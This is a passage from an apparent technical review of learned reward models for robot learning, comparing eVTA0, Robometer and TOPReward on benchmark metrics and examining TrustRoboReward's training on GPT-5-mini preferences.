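| TOPReward (4B) | 0.71 / 0.79 | −0.58 / −0.81 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.20 / 0.14 |
| GVL with GPT-5 | 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
| VLAC-8B, fine-tuned | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.42 |
| Robometer, original | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.09 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.47 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.85 / 0.65 |
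| eVTA0 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.94 |

On Meta-World, TOPReward and eVTA0 have almost the same VOC, so they would look equally good on successful videos alone. But TOPReward's output also rises when the video runs backwards, as it would if it tracked only elapsed time. TOPReward is also poor at telling successes from failures.

Reversed videos of successes only partly substitute for videos of failures. A reward model that scores one frame at a time gives each frame the same value in either direction, so reversing the video adds no information. Reversed successes also lack the events that make real attempts fail, such as a dropped bowl.

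A model that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so the original Robometer is only slightly better than that baseline, and TOPReward is far worse. eVTA0 gets a Kendall's tau of 1.00 on some groups of tasks, so the score apparently uses only pairs with one success and one failure. If so, a tau of 0.94 means that 97% of those pairs are in the right order.

eVTA0 has an important advantage in this comparison because of its training data. For each benchmark, it trained on 1,600 rollouts from the same kind of policy that produced the test rollouts. Robometer was fine-tuned on about half as many trajectories, made up of 400 demonstrations and 452 failures. Those failures were also of a different kind, because the researchers made them by disturbing the actions in demonstrations.

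The results support training a reward model on a policy's own failures, but they don't show that training on success labels works better than training on preferences. A fairer test could fine-tune Robometer on comparisons made from the same 1,600 rollouts, with each success preferred to each failure on the same task.

### Whether better scores led to better policies

Wu and colleagues also trained policies on LIBERO, starting each time from the same pretrained policy and allowing 6,400 episodes. eVTA0's reward raised the success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across the four groups of tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, eVTA0 raised success by 10.8 points and a hand-written reward raised it by 2.2, while a reward for success alone lowered it by 1.4 and Robometer lowered it by 13.8.

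Wu and colleagues link Robometer's result to its weaker scores on the policy's rollouts. How convincing this is depends on which version supplied the reward. These are the scores on the same long tasks:

| Model | VOC | VROC | Squared error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, original | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| eVTA0 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

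The original version's scores would easily explain a harmful reward, but the fine-tuned version's would not, because it scores higher than eVTA0 on both tests of temporal consistency and nearly the same on both tests of outcome distinction. The table therefore gives no reason to expect the gap of almost 25 points between the policies.

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change rank correlations, but it can make waiting earn more reward than finishing if success ends the episode. Wu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting 1 from eVTA0's output, so that waiting is penalized. The subtraction changes neither VOC nor Kendall's tau. If a reward with good scores trains a bad policy, an added constant is one possible cause, so it is worth checking whether the episodes have become longer.

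Chance may also account for part of the gap, since the training configuration lists a single random seed. Testing each policy on 500 episodes keeps the standard error of its success rate to about 2 percentage points, but that error doesn't include variation between training runs.

In experiments on real robots, Wu and colleagues updated eVTA0 with new rollouts as the policy improved. Overall success was 8 to 12 points higher than with a fixed eVTA0 trained on the same accumulated data. Updating makes sense for this kind of reward because the probability of success depends on which policy is acting. A weak policy may usually fail after gripping a bowl by its edge, while a stronger one recovers. The correct output for that state therefore changes during training, so if two eVTA0 checkpoints give different outputs, neither is necessarily wrong.

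### Preferences from an AI teacher

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model partly on preferences from GPT-5-mini instead of people. GPT-5-mini scored robot videos from 1 to 5 for progress, and separately compared pairs of videos of the same task. It also scored and compared answers to questions about the videos, so that the reward model would learn to recognise what a scene contains.

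In about 20% of the pairs in the training data, the teacher gave one item a higher score but preferred the other in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues resolve these conflicts by keeping the comparisons and changing the scores as little as possible. Suppose the comparisons put four videos in order from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The new scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

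This removes every reversal from the training data, so the absence of reversals isn't evidence that the labels are right. If the teacher's comparison was wrong and its scores were right, the method makes the scores worse. The method also loses some information, because the middle two videos now have the same score although the teacher preferred one of them.

The evidence for trusting the comparisons comes from human rankings. Wang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare human experts' rankings with those of four AI models, including GPT-5-mini. Rankings based on pairwise comparisons matched the experts' rankings better than those based on scores. This is a sensible way to check a teacher before collecting thousands of its labels. But a reward model trained on those labels can make errors that its teacher doesn't, so it should also be compared with human rankings.

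On the paper's own benchmark, the trained model got 78.0% overall, almost matching its teacher's 78.1%. RoboReward-4B, an earlier model trained only on progress scores, got 67.8%. The new model's scores and comparisons agreed with each other 71.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for RoboReward-4B, so more than a quarter still conflicted even though the training labels no longer did. The overall figure also includes the questions about the videos, so it is only a rough guide to how well the model would reward a robot.

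Wang and colleagues report that their model, which scored better than RoboReward, also guided policy training better on a separate robot benchmark, PAIBench-G. However, their model differs from RoboReward in using preferences, questions about the scene and corrected scores, so we can't attribute the improvement to the preferences alone.
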